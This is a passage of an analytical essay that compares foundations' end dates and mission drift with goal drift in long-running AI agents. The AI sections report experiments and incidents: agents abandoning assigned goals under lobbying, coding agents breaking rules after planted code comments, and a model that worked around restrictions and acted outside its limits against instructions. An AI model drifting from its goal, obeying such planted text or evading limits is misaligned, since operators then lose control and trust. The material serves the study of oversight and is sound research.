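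An end date is still easier to defend than a statement of purpose, because trustees can argue for decades about whether a grant serves the public welfare, but a date such as 2045 needs no interpretation. The date also has to be followed only once, rather than every year as a purpose does. How secure it is depends on where the founder records it, and the test is whether it would still bind a board that had lost interest in the founder's aim.

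### A wish, a clause or an outside limit

Trustees can cancel an end date that is only the founder's informal wish, because ignoring it breaks no rule. Olin's wish was carried out because the date came while people who shared his views were still in charge. A founder who relies on a wish therefore needs to set a date early enough that the trustees he chose are still in office.

A clause in the governing documents is stronger than a founder's wish only if the board needs someone else's consent to change it. Most US founders choose between two legal forms, the nonprofit corporation and the charitable trust. In a corporation, a simple majority of the board can usually amend the articles. State officials check little more than the formalities, and when Mayer wrote, New York was the only state that required a court's approval. The IRS also receives a copy, but it has no duty to check whether a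 foundation obeys its own documents, and it audited only 350 of the 56,658 returns that private foundations filed in 1998. In most states, then, a clause in a corporation's articles would bind a drifted board hardly more than the founder's wish would, though the vote to remove it would leave a record.

The trustees of a charitable trust generally need a court's permission to change its terms, and the state attorney general normally takes part in the case. This is the nearest thing to an outside limit that a US founder can arrange alone, and it can bind a board that no longer shares the aim. But the trustees might simply stay open without asking, and then somebody would have to sue them. Mayer notes that attorneys general seldom bring such cases, and mostly when a change would directly affect much of a community, as the sale of a hospital would. A foundation that goes on making grants after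 its closing date is unlikely to provoke the same alarm. (Someone who runs an AI system may have a simpler outside limit, the power to switch it off.)

### Joseph Rowntree's temporary trusts

In December 1904 the English chocolate maker Joseph Rowntree set up three trusts, one permanent and two with a time limit. The permanent one, the Village Trust, built a model village outside York. The Charitable Trust and the Social Service Trust were to end within 35 years. He separated these two because the law did not count political work as charity, and he wanted the Social Service Trust to be free to do it. In *The Founder's Memorandum*, Rowntree (1904) gave a reason for the limit much like Olin's. The original trustees would probably run both trusts for most of that time, and they were "closely in sympathy with my general thoughts and aims."

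All three organizations outlived the 35 years. The Borthwick Institute for Archives' *Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust Archive* places the Social Service Trust's limit in its memorandum and articles of association. The directors technically complied. In 1938 they resolved to continue, and in December 1939 they dissolved the trust and transferred all its property to a new one, which had a 30-year term and soon took the old name. The Charitable Trust also continued. Its Charity Commission register entry, *Governing document: The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust*, gives a founding deed of November 1939 and leaves the choice of charitable purposes to the trustees' "uncontrolled discretion."

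Rowntree had allowed this, though it looks like an evasion. His memorandum let the trustees wind up by spending the capital, giving the property to the Village Trust, or creating new trusts if they knew people who would carry out his general aims. The directors of the new Social Service Trust included his son Seebohm and his nephew Arnold, who had both sat on the first board. In the 1939 renewal, people Rowntree had chosen used an option he had given them, so it wasn't drift.

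The next renewal is harder to classify. When the 30 years ran out in 1969, the directors continued the trust indefinitely, with a review of its activities every ten years. They broke no instruction, because Rowntree had let his trustees hand the money on to a new trust and decide how and when it should close. But he had justified the original limit by saying that people close to him would be in charge. That was no longer true by 1969, when the chairman was someone who had joined the board 13 years after Rowntree's death.

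It is also unclear whether the trust's aims drifted, and if so, when. In *The Joseph Rowntree Inheritance* (Smith, Dixon and Coltman, 2004), the trusts' centenary booklet, the director Trevor Smith writes that the Social Service Trust mostly avoided politics for more than 50 years, seemingly against Rowntree's intentions. Smith joined the board in 1975 and helped to make the trust more political, so he had a reason to see that change as a return to the founder's aims. His criticism fits the early years badly, since Rowntree was chairman until he died in 1925. Between 1905 and 1939 the trust also spent about 45 percent of its money on newspapers, a use he had suggested in his memorandum. But if Smith is right about the later part of those 50 years, the trust strayed while Rowntree's relatives and associates still ran it, and directors born after his death helped to bring it back, which is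 the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for an end date.

The permanent Village Trust also changed. An Act of Parliament in 1959 widened its powers to include research, and the Charity Commission's *Governing document: The Joseph Rowntree Foundation* lists 11 deeds that amended its terms between 1920 and 2016. Rowntree might not have objected, since he urged his trustees to drop any purpose that had "ceased to be vital and pressing."

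### The Gates Foundation and the 1969 proposal

The change in the Gates Foundation's closing date was also the founder's own decision. In 2025, Bill Gates announced that the foundation would close in 2045. The old plan was to close it 20 years after the last founder's death, so 2045 was already the earliest it could have closed. If Gates, who was born in 1955, lives to 90, no board will have to run the foundation for long without him. Mintz and Hagle treat the decision as an example of a living donor's freedom to choose. It is little evidence of whether a date can bind an unwilling board, because the person with the most authority over the date wanted to change it. He could presumably have chosen a later date too.

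The 25-year limit that Senator Gore proposed in 1969 would have been harder for a drifted board to cancel than any private arrangement, because the board would have had to persuade Congress to change the law. Gore's amendment echoed earlier suggestions by Congressman Wright Patman, a strong critic of foundations. The Senate rejected the amendment before any foundation had such a limit to abandon, so its defeat wasn't a case of drift.

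Supporters of a compulsory limit can draw on Rosenwald's arguments against perpetuity. The Philanthropy Roundtable quotes, with disapproval, the Stanford professor Rob Reich's view that the state must always keep the right to intervene in a philanthropic endowment, which is a broader power than setting a time limit. But Mayer argues that the donor's choice of how long a foundation should last is a fundamental part of donor intent, so a compulsory limit would override the donor. Mintz and Hagle add that freedom over spending is a hallmark of American philanthropy.

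Mayer's objection is strong against a single limit for all foundations, which would have closed faithful ones along with drifted ones, but it has no force against a law that enforced only the dates founders chose. Either law would need a rule to stop a foundation from giving its whole fortune to a new foundation just before the deadline, as the Rowntree directors did.

### Precise terms and the Barnes Foundation

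The alternatives to an end date are meant to keep a foundation on its mission while it stays open. A foundation that stays open can recover from a lapse, as the Daniels Fund did, but these safeguards have to work for as long as it exists.

The simplest alternative is a precise written purpose. Mayer considers this the most important step for a founder who relies on the law, because plain words are harder to dispute than a dead founder's intentions. But a precise purpose doesn't affect who joins the board, and it can go out of date, as Franklin's did.

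Albert Barnes left unusually exact terms for the foundation he created near Philadelphia in 1922 to teach art appreciation. He gave it a collection that included 180 Renoirs and 69 Cézannes. According to Abbinante's *Protecting "Donor Intent" in Charitable Foundations*, every painting had to stay where it was when Barnes died. The trustees could not lend or sell any of them, charge for entry or hold receptions in the gallery, and they could invest only in low-yielding government securities. Barnes declared that the article containing these rules, and four other articles, could not be amended.

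The first major departure from Barnes's terms came in 1961, ten years after his death, when the state used a court order and a threat to the foundation's tax exemption to force it to open to the public two days a week. Otherwise the trustees mostly kept to his terms while Violette de Mazia, one of the last trustees he had appointed himself, was alive. After she died in 1988, Lincoln University, a small Black institution to which Barnes had given the right to name trustees, controlled all the appointments.

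The new president, Richard Glanton, and his fellow trustees said Barnes's restrictions were damaging the building and the foundation's work. They proposed selling some paintings but dropped the idea after public criticism. Then they asked a court to let part of the collection tour the world. The court agreed in 1992, ruling that the ban on lending was an administrative matter and that the tour was necessary for the larger purpose of art education. The tour raised more than $17 million. With the emergency over, the trustees asked for further changes. The courts let them charge $5 for entry, open more often and hold fundraising events, but refused a $10 fee and a six-day week. In 2012 the collection moved to a new building in central Philadelphia, again with a court's permission.

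Abbinante takes Barnes's side and argues that the trustees had turned a school into a museum. The trustees' supporters thought that education was the purpose and the rest was detail. Glanton, the president, reportedly called Barnes's educational views "hokum," which is good evidence that he, at least, no longer shared the founder's aim. But the shortage of money was real, and Barnes had caused much of it. Some of the securities he required earned less than 3 percent a year, and the endowment fell behind inflation. Even Abbinante would have let the trustees change the investment rule. Abbinante's best point is that Barnes had planned for failure by allowing the trustees to give the collection to another institution if his system of teaching became unworkable, but they chose to rewrite the terms instead.

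An even stricter document probably wouldn't have saved Barnes's plan. In *Embracing the Tension* (2016), a paper on enforcing and modifying donors' terms, Harvey Dale doubts that courts would uphold a complete ban on changes once the terms had become unlawful, impossible or wasteful. In 1867 a Massachusetts court refused to let a donor make his trustees answerable to no one. Needing court approval did slow the Barnes trustees and give their opponents a chance to object. But a court protects the public's interest in a charity as well as the founder's wishes, and in 1961 the public's interest was a reason to depart from those wishes.

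### Board seats and supermajorities

Founders can also give outside organizations the right to fill some board seats. This keeps a self-perpetuating board from filling every seat with its friends, a cause of drift that precise wording doesn't address. An outside representative doesn't owe the seat to the other trustees and, as a director, could also sue the foundation if the majority abandoned its purpose.

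The outside organization may itself drift. Mayer's example is the YMCA in the United States, which began as an evangelical Christian body and became much more secular, so a founder could not have relied on it to keep a foundation evangelical. Even an organization that stays the same may want the foundation's money for its own ends. Charles and Marie Robertson's foundation, established in 1961, supported Princeton University's school of public and international affairs, and Princeton controlled a majority of the foundation's board. In 2002 the Robertson family sued, claiming that the school produced too few foreign-service professionals and that the university was trying to mix the foundation's endowment with its own. At the Barnes Foundation, too, trustees named by an outside institution sought the changes.

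A supermajority rule, which requires more than a simple majority for certain decisions, lets loyal trustees block those decisions as long as enough of them remain. In one of Mayer's sample bylaws, outside organizations fill three of seven board seats, and an amendment needs two-thirds of the directors, or five votes. The three outside directors can block any amendment if they all vote against it.

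Without outside seats, a supermajority rule delays a change only slightly. On the board of nine friends that replaces one member every two years, newcomers can change the charter after 10 years under majority rule, or after 12 if an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes. If it needs all nine, the last friend can block it for almost 18 years, but a single trustee can also block a change that the founder would have wanted.

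Supermajority rules protect an end date better than they protect a purpose. A board can drift far from the founder's purpose through its choice of grants without amending anything, so the members still loyal to that purpose may never have an amendment to vote against. But the board has to pass an amendment to cancel a closing date openly, and a large enough minority can block it. The founder must apply the same voting rule to changes in the rule itself, or a bare majority could abolish the rule and then cancel the date.

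### People who can sue

A right to sue helps only if its holder is alive and willing to use it. For many decades US law generally gave donors no right to enforce the terms of a charitable trust, but by April 2016, 31 states and the District of Columbia had enacted the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that lets the founder of a charitable trust sue. The danger of drift, however, is greatest after the founder dies. New York also lets living donors sue but denies that right to their heirs.

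Harvey Dale suggests that donors either name successors who can sue or set out a process for appointing them. A donor can also put the money in a separate foundation, which pays it to the charity in installments for as long as the charity follows the terms. This is a strong check on the charity because the people running it never control the whole fortune. But the donor then has to rely on the separate foundation's trustees to stay faithful and to choose faithful successors, so the same problem recurs there.

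Under a "gift over", money given to one charity passes to a second if the first breaks the terms. Dale discusses this for gifts to existing charities, but a founder might use it to enforce an end date, by providing that whatever the foundation still holds on a certain day goes to a named hospital. The hospital would have a financial reason to enforce the date even if it didn't share the founder's aims, and that motive is likely to last longer than loyalty to him.

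The founder should name a charity for this role, not his own family. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a clause that sends the money to private people generally overrides a court's power to modify the trust only if it takes effect in the trust's first 21 years or returns the money to a founder who is still alive. But a charity such as the hospital might accept a payment in return for leaving the foundation alone, or the trustees might give everything to an ally the day before the deadline. The arrangement also does nothing about drift before the closing date unless the founder adds a condition about how the trustees use the money, and a court would find that condition harder to judge than a date.

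### A vote to continue

Instead of setting a fixed end date, a founder can require the trustees to review the foundation every ten years or so and close it unless they vote to continue. This guards mainly against inertia. For example, a charity for a disease that has disappeared can't survive merely because nobody proposed closing it.

The Rowntree trust's first renewal involved such a review. Before the old trust ended, Seebohm Rowntree wrote a memorandum on what should replace its existing work. He expected newspapers to take less of its money, thought temperance had become less urgent and left housing to the Village Trust. He proposed social investigation, social work and politics instead, and his fellow directors agreed. The approaching deadline had made them reconsider the whole program, as his father would probably have wished.

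But both times its term ran out, the directors chose to continue. A board that has drifted has at least as much reason to vote that way, because its members presumably approve of what they are doing. An ordinary vote to continue therefore fails the same test as an informal wish. It might pass if outsiders made the decision, or if staying open required a large majority.

Suppose the board of nine friends needs six votes to keep the foundation open. After ten years, the four remaining friends could still close it against the wishes of five newcomers. After twelve years, six newcomers could keep it open without any of the friends' votes. To protect against drift, the first review would have to come by the tenth year, when the friends would have to give up a foundation in which they still held nearly half the seats.

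## Do AI systems drift when they run for a long time?

AI agents sometimes move away from an assigned goal during a long run. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pushed agents toward a different goal, and some models resisted far better than others. There is little evidence that an agent left alone moves steadily further from its task over days or weeks. But few studies have followed agents for that long, and several studies of "drift" measured something other than a change of goal.

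### Where drift can start

A foundation's board drifts mainly because new people join it. An AI agent's weights normally stay fixed during a run, so its drift usually has to start in the text it reads (its context, stored notes or instructions).

Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context, including their own earlier output. An agent that has bought the same kind of stock 50 times has 50 examples of that behavior in its context, and perhaps one sentence telling it to do something else. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, lists among the safety problems of long runs the risk that compressing a long context will silently erase material. An agent's notes can also leave out a detail, confuse two similar cases or keep a fact that is no longer true.

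Instructions can also change. A developer may rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads first, or a user may ask for something new. This isn't drift if these people have the right to redirect the agent. But an agent may also follow instructions it finds in web pages, emails and comments in files, even if the people who wrote them have no such right.

Further training does change the weights. If a developer trains a model on records of its own past work, a habit from one run could in principle carry over to every later run. None of the experiments below tested this.

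### Forgetting, incompetence and changed goals

Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce the electricity its offices use. Two weeks later, the agent may have forgotten that one office has moved, which is a loss of information. It may spend hours resending a failed request to the power company, which is a loss of competence. Or it may be reducing the electricity bill instead, by finding a cheaper supplier while the offices use as much power as before. Only the last failure is goal drift. As with trustees who have drifted, better information or greater ability wouldn't correct it.

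The distinction is less clear if the lost fact is part of the goal. If the agent's notes omit the words "without closing any of them," the agent may close an office while competently following the rest of its instructions. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two such failures. In "commitment drift," the goal is missing from the later context. In "binding drift," the goal and the thing it refers to are both still in the context, but the model fails to connect them, so it might try to save electricity in the wrong building. The two failures need different repairs, and a single drift score can't show which one occurred.

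Goal drift is also hard to notice as it happens. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that it builds gradually through actions that each look plausible, much as a microfinance lender can stop serving its poorest clients through a series of sensible loans. Developers often make an agent write a plan first and check the result before it finishes. But the agent may not follow its plan, and the final check may find the problem only after most of the work is done.

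### A simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, began the current line of experiments on goal drift. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave each one a goal in its system prompt, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model bought and sold shares one quarter at a time. Meanwhile it received arguments for profit, in emails from staff and investors and in news articles about more profitable competitors, but no order to change its goal. In other runs the goal was profit and the arguments were for lower emissions.

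The drift score compares each run with one in which nobody pressured the agent. If an agent invests 80 percent of its budget in suitable shares without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, it scores 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum. Arike and colleagues ran each test 20 times on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024.

All four models drifted over 30 quarters of pressure. With an ordinary prompt, their scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. In the profit runs, the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted more than the two weaker ones. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent that this was its "one and only goal," reduced drift significantly in every case.

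Messages worked best when they appealed to the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that developers train into their models. An email saying that higher profits would help pension funds, for example, had more effect than a blunt demand. So the agents may have been moving partly toward values they learned in training, not just following the most recent message.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to its real goal of cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterward. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64 quarters, when its context contained more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about as much text as a novel. In 240 runs of this kind, its purchases never scored above zero for drift. Its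 only failure was sometimes not selling all the shares it had bought during the profit phase.

The other models were also worse at selling the old shares than at choosing new ones, which looks more like inertia than a new goal. But when the researchers asked the agents at the end what their goal was, the models that had drifted most were the most likely to name the wrong one. GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

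Arike and colleagues also tried to find the cause. They first replaced the profit phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Drift fell sharply in nearly every case, so the distance between the instruction and the decision can't have been the main cause. They then kept the messages the agent had received but replaced its own replies with random strings. The more of these replies the context contained, the worse the agent did afterward, which suggests it was copying the pattern of its earlier behavior. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Still, an agent's earlier behavior seems to have mattered more than how long it had been running.

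The experiment was artificial, since few real agents have to choose between two opposite goals while their colleagues lobby them every quarter. It was also too easy for the best model, and Arike and colleagues advised against using it to compare later ones. They noted that agents were already doing work that required millions of tokens. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that more recent models mostly keep to their goal under pressure in the same simulation, but often drift when they continue from the context of a weaker agent that has drifted.

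### Coding agents that break their instructions

A more realistic experiment found drift in newer models, mainly when their instructions conflicted with security or privacy. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming tasks in a row and one rule to follow throughout, which favored one value over another. In one version, the agent had to export customers' records with their personal details intact, because the company needed complete data and an agreement authorized the export. In the opposite version, it had to make the records anonymous. Comments in the code then gave reasons against whichever rule the agent had. Other pairs of rules opposed security to convenience and security to speed.

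Saebo and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs for each version. GPT-5 mini never broke the rule to export full records when the code contained no such comments, but almost always broke it when the comments were present. When the rule favored speed over security, GPT-5 mini's violations rose from none on the first task to 100 percent by the ninth. Both GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke the rule about convenience more often as the run went on, but they rarely broke rules that favored security or privacy. The researchers call this drift asymmetric. Training seems to affect the models somewhat as professional standards affect a foundation's staff, who may find some of the founder's instructions much easier to abandon than others.

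Grok Code Fast 1 drifted little overall, but under pressure it exported personal data that it should have anonymized. Drift therefore doesn't always make a model more cautious.

Some of this may not have been drift. Some of the comments were written as casual tips from a fellow programmer, but others were written as mandatory notices that followed a legal audit. A human programmer who found such a notice might reasonably stop exporting the data and ask a manager. If the notice was genuine, an agent that obeyed it may have served the company better than one that kept to the rule. But the agent had no good way to check whether it was genuine, and Saebo and colleagues point out that an attacker with access to the code could invent a security problem to make an agent disobey its legitimate instructions.

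The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of persuasion, because an agent on its ninth task had read many more hostile comments than one on its first. The runs without comments are more informative about time alone, and most of them showed few violations. The main exception was the rule about convenience, which required the agent to write passwords directly into the code. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it more often as the run went on. But when another model searched the agents' output for deliberate violations, it didn't confirm these cases. Saebo and colleagues therefore suspect that the agents failed to follow the rule rather than decided to ignore it, which would be a loss of competence, not a change of goal.

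### What agents forget between sessions

An agent with persistent memory can lose a lot of information without any change in its weights or its goal. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, which tests agents over 50 to 200 sessions. The main tests lasted 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, and covered settings such as a research assistant, a personal planner and a software project. At ten points between session 8 and session 50, the researchers asked the agents questions with definite answers about things that had come up earlier.

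They distinguish four kinds of aging. In compression aging, a fact disappears when the agent summarizes or rewrites its notes. The share of facts missing at session 50 depends on the kind of memory and the model that maintains it.

| Kind of memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record that the agent searches | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Notes the model manages itself | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
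| Summary | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
| Consolidated notes | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 kept almost everything when it managed its own notes, but it lost far more than the older Haiku 4.5 when it had to maintain a summary or consolidated notes.

Keeping a full record prevents these losses, but it doesn't ensure that the agent finds the right fact. In interference aging, similar entries accumulate and the agent retrieves the wrong one. With a simple searchable record, accuracy on facts that were still in storage fell by 29 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-4o mini, which the researchers examined more closely, seldom answered "I don't know." It increasingly gave another person's value instead, so its answers looked as confident as before.

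Revision aging occurs when a fact changes and the agent keeps using the old version. A planning assistant might keep enforcing a diet after the user has given it up. Agents using the memory system MemoryOS gave outdated answers for 78 to 87 percent of the facts that had changed.

Maintenance aging follows something people do to the agent, such as replacing its model. Zhu and colleagues switched models at session 30 and compared the result with an identical run without the switch. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over consolidated notes from Haiku 4.5, the share of stored facts that survived to the end was 64 percentage points lower. The switch hardly affected searchable records, because the model doesn't rewrite them. The researchers also mention prompt revisions as routine, but their experiments replaced the model instead.

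All of this evidence is about whether agents remember facts, not whether they keep their goals. An agent that forgets a client's budget may still be trying to serve that client. An agent could presumably lose its goal in the same way if the goal is recorded only in notes that it keeps rewriting. Many systems avoid this by repeating the main instruction at the start of each session, but that doesn't protect smaller conditions that a user mentioned only once, say in the fifth session.

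AgingBench probably underestimates how often forgetting causes trouble, because its main questions indicate what the agent should look for. When Zhu and colleagues instead gave the agents tasks that depended on the same fact, such as writing an email to "my gym," the agents did worse. Most of the failed replies looked finished, and the agents asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of them.

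### Does drift keep growing?

As with a foundation, the case for stopping an agent early depends on how its drift develops over time. The most alarming figures come from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which describes teams of agents that deteriorate faster and faster. Drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting teams complete 51 percent of their tasks, compared with 87 percent for stable teams.

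These results come from a simulation. Rath modeled 847 workflows using what he took to be the typical behavior of GPT-4 and Claude models, and didn't measure any running agents. The paper is easy to misread on this point because its limitations section mentions data from financial services and observation periods of up to 18 months. In a simulation, those months are simulated time. The accelerating decline shows what would happen if agents behaved as Rath assumed, so it can't be evidence that they do.

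Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, measures real models over long runs, some longer than 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap*, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the context window was. They are mainly failures of competence, and they happen suddenly, which averages can hide. If a fifth of the runs collapse, each at a different time, average performance will decline smoothly even though no single agent declined that way.

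Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. They compared three smaller models, two versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 7B, with GPT-4.1, which served as the standard of faithful behavior. At each turn of a conversation they measured how far the smaller model's probabilities for the next words differed from GPT-4.1's. Their model of how this difference, *D*, changes is

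*D*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *D*<sub>*t*</sub> + *g*(*D*<sub>*t*</sub>) + *η*<sub>*t*</sub> − *δ*<sub>*t*</sub>

where *g* is the systematic tendency to move toward or away from the standard, *η* is random variation and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. If *g* becomes negative when *D* is large, the model is pulled back whenever it strays too far, and *D* settles around a stable level. Reminders lower that level. If the pull removes half of the remaining gap at each turn, for example, only a sixteenth of the initial gap is left after four turns, apart from random variation.

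Researchers tested for drift in two kinds of conversation. In one, over eight turns, a model had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points of 100 to 200 words while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In the other, models played customers with fixed goals in conversations about shopping and air travel. The models' difference from GPT-4.1 fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the customer conversations, reminding the models of their goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced this difference by 6 to 12 percent. Average scores from another model, which judged how well the replies fit the customer's goal and character, rose from about 2.8 out of 5 to about 3.4.

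The results are good evidence that drift needn't accumulate over a short conversation, but weaker evidence that something pulls a straying model back. A small model's word choices differ from GPT-4.1's from the start, so a stable difference may just mean that they are different models, not that one drifted and then stopped. Dongre and colleagues argue for a pull by showing that a high value of *D* tends to be followed by a fall. But that would also happen if *D* varied at random around a fixed level, with nothing carried over from one turn to the next, and the fitted numbers for the larger Llama model and for GPT-4.1 itself are very close to that case. For the smaller Llama model with reminders, the fitted equation even implies swings that grow over time instead of settling.

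The effect of the reminders varied by model. In the rewriting task, the estimated stable level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. The runs lasted eight turns, which is very short compared with the work of an agent that operates for days.

### A theorem about agents that change themselves

An older theoretical result gives more reason to worry about very long runs, though it concerns a different kind of system. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies an idealized agent that can, at every step, rewrite how it makes decisions. Everitt and colleagues had shown that this ability is harmless if the agent always makes the best possible choice, because such an agent would not replace itself with a worse one. Tětek and colleagues show that even a slight imperfection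 can remove this guarantee.

Suppose the agent's choices are always within a small amount *ε* of the best possible value as judged at the start, and that it discounts the future, so that a benefit one step later counts for only *γ* times as much. A loss of size *L* at step *t* then counts for only *γ*<sup>*t*−1</sup>*L* at the start, and the agent can accept a change that causes it as long as this discounted amount is at most *ε*. The loss can therefore be as large as *ε*/*γ*<sup>*t*−1</sup>, which grows exponentially with *t* until it reaches 1/(1 − *γ*), the most the agent could have achieved.

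For example, let *γ* be 0.99 and let each step be worth at most 1, so the most an agent can achieve is 100. If *ε* is 0.01, the agent starts within 0.01% of that maximum. The possible loss grows tenfold about every 230 steps and reaches the full 100 after about 920.

An agent that makes perfect choices but has a slightly wrong goal, slightly wrong beliefs or too much impatience does some harm, but the harm doesn't increase over time. Such an agent protects its slightly wrong goal from further change, whereas small errors can add up when each board in a series passes on an imperfect copy of the founder's aim.

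The theorem makes strong assumptions: the agent can change itself in any way and at any time, nobody can correct it, and the changes have no direct effects on the world or on how the agent values its results. It also assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, although the people who rely on it may care just as much about later years. Most importantly, the result describes the worst case. Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do this badly, and that the deterioration could be much slower.

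The theorem is consistent with the finding that drift levels off. It concerns agents with unlimited power to change themselves, while the models in the conversation experiments had fixed weights and could change only the text they would read next. An agent that writes its own notes and tools is between these cases, because it can affect its later behavior, but only through how a fixed model uses those notes and tools. Neither result shows how such an agent would behave after a month.

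### What developers have seen

Developers have begun to report on agents that run much longer than those in most published experiments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and given to a limited number of the company's staff. OpenAI credits the model with disproving a long-standing mathematical conjecture, but it also took unwanted actions that the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model further and then restored limited access with closer monitoring.

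The company blamed the model's persistence. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* quotes the company's explanation that earlier models would "simply stop and return to the user" when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In some cases the model acted outside its limits, against explicit instructions.

The model seems to have kept pursuing its task while disregarding the conditions attached to it, so this was not clearly goal drift. Forgetting may have contributed. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, OpenAI retrained the model to remember users' instructions better on long tasks. This is also an example of further training as a remedy for straying from instructions, rather than a cause.

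OpenAI added a monitor that examines the whole run and can stop it automatically, because single steps may look harmless even when the sequence isn't. Individual incidents aren't enough to determine whether the model changed during a run, because they don't show whether it was more likely to break a rule on its second day than in its first hour.

A long run can be more dangerous than a short one even if the agent doesn't change. OpenAI says that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If each action has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one violation is about 10 percent after 100 actions and more than 99 percent after 5,000.

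## Would limiting an AI system's running time limit its drift?

A time limit can reduce an AI agent's drift, but only if the next run starts from something that hasn't drifted. If the new run reads the old one's conversation or notes, it can pick up the drift from them. A limit also reduces only the risk that grows during a run. If the risk of a violation is the same for every action, 50 runs of 100 actions are as likely to include one as a single run of 5,000.

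### What a limit can end

When a foundation closes, its board, staff and endowment all end at the same time. The parts of an AI system can end separately. Its operator can delete the context and keep the notes, or replace the model and keep everything else. A time limit could therefore apply to any of five things, including a deployment, which is a model set up for a particular job with its own instructions, tools and permissions.

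| What ends | Drift this can remove | What can carry drift past the end |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation | Misreadings and habits in the context | Notes saved for later sessions |
| An agent's run | The same, and the agent's current plan | Notes, and the files or purchases it leaves behind |
| Persistent memory | Mistaken or distorted notes | Copies of the notes, and work already done |
| A deployment | Changes to its instructions and permissions | The model's weights |
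| A model version | Changes that training made to the weights | Notes, and training data the old model produced |

The agent that was supposed to reduce electricity use in its company's offices is now reducing the bill instead. If emails about costs caused the change, a new conversation without those emails should correct it. But if the agent has written "main aim: lower the bill" in its notes, the next conversation will begin with the same mistake. If managers have added so many requests about costs to the system prompt that they crowd out the original aim, neither a new conversation nor erasing the notes will help. And if the company has trained the model on records of this work, the habit may be in the weights, and only a different version of the model would be free of it.

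Ending more than necessary has drawbacks. Replacing the model is the most thorough way to remove a habit from the weights, but Zhu and colleagues found that a new model can lose many of the facts in notes it takes over. An operator should therefore find out where the drift is before deciding what to end.

### Limits that companies and researchers have tried or proposed

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a cap of five chat turns per session and 50 per day in 2023, soon after the company added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. A turn is one question and one reply. The company said very long sessions could confuse the model. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the context. Search Engine Journal reported that Bing could become repetitive and unhelpful in sessions of 15 or more questions, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on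 Bing, plans to increase cap even further* adds that it sometimes went off topic or gave rude answers.

By Microsoft's figures, most users found their answer within five turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the cap should have inconvenienced few people. But users complained about it on social media. The following week Microsoft, which could change the limits whenever it liked, raised them to six turns per session and 60 per day and said it intended to bring back longer chats.

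Such short sessions work for a search chatbot because most questions don't depend on earlier ones. An agent that has spent three weeks on a job would lose much more by starting again.

The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain has proposed limiting the number of steps an AI agent can take. In a podcast interview, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), he borrowed the idea from the internet, where data travels in small units called packets. A badly configured network could pass a packet around in circles forever, so each packet has a "time to live," a maximum number of hops between routers, after which a router discards it. Zittrain thinks an agent should also stop after a certain number of steps "until it is reanimated through human intervention." Other people could see the limit, so an agent allowed a million steps would attract suspicion.

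Zittrain worried about agents that people start and then forget. Someone could pay for ten years of computing in advance, or spend $500 on a bot that torments a particular person wherever their name appears online. The bot would continue long after its owner had forgotten the grudge. Like the trustees who defended Stephen Girard's admission rule, it would be carrying out an instruction that should have lapsed. Zittrain's limit is therefore mainly a remedy for the dead hand, since the bot would not have drifted.

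The same limit would correct drift only if the person who revives the agent examines its work and removes whatever has gone wrong. Zittrain gives a reason to doubt that people would do this when he describes users who grant an app every permission it requests because they want to see a hamster dance. Still, his model has one clear advantage over a foundation's vote to continue, because the router enforces a packet's limit and the packet cannot change it.

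Tools for building agents commonly let developers cap the steps, time or money that a single run can use, often to control costs or stop an endless loop. Such a cap may also limit drift, but that isn't its purpose, so a developer who can afford a longer run will probably raise it even if the agent has begun to drift.

### Agents with a fixed number of steps

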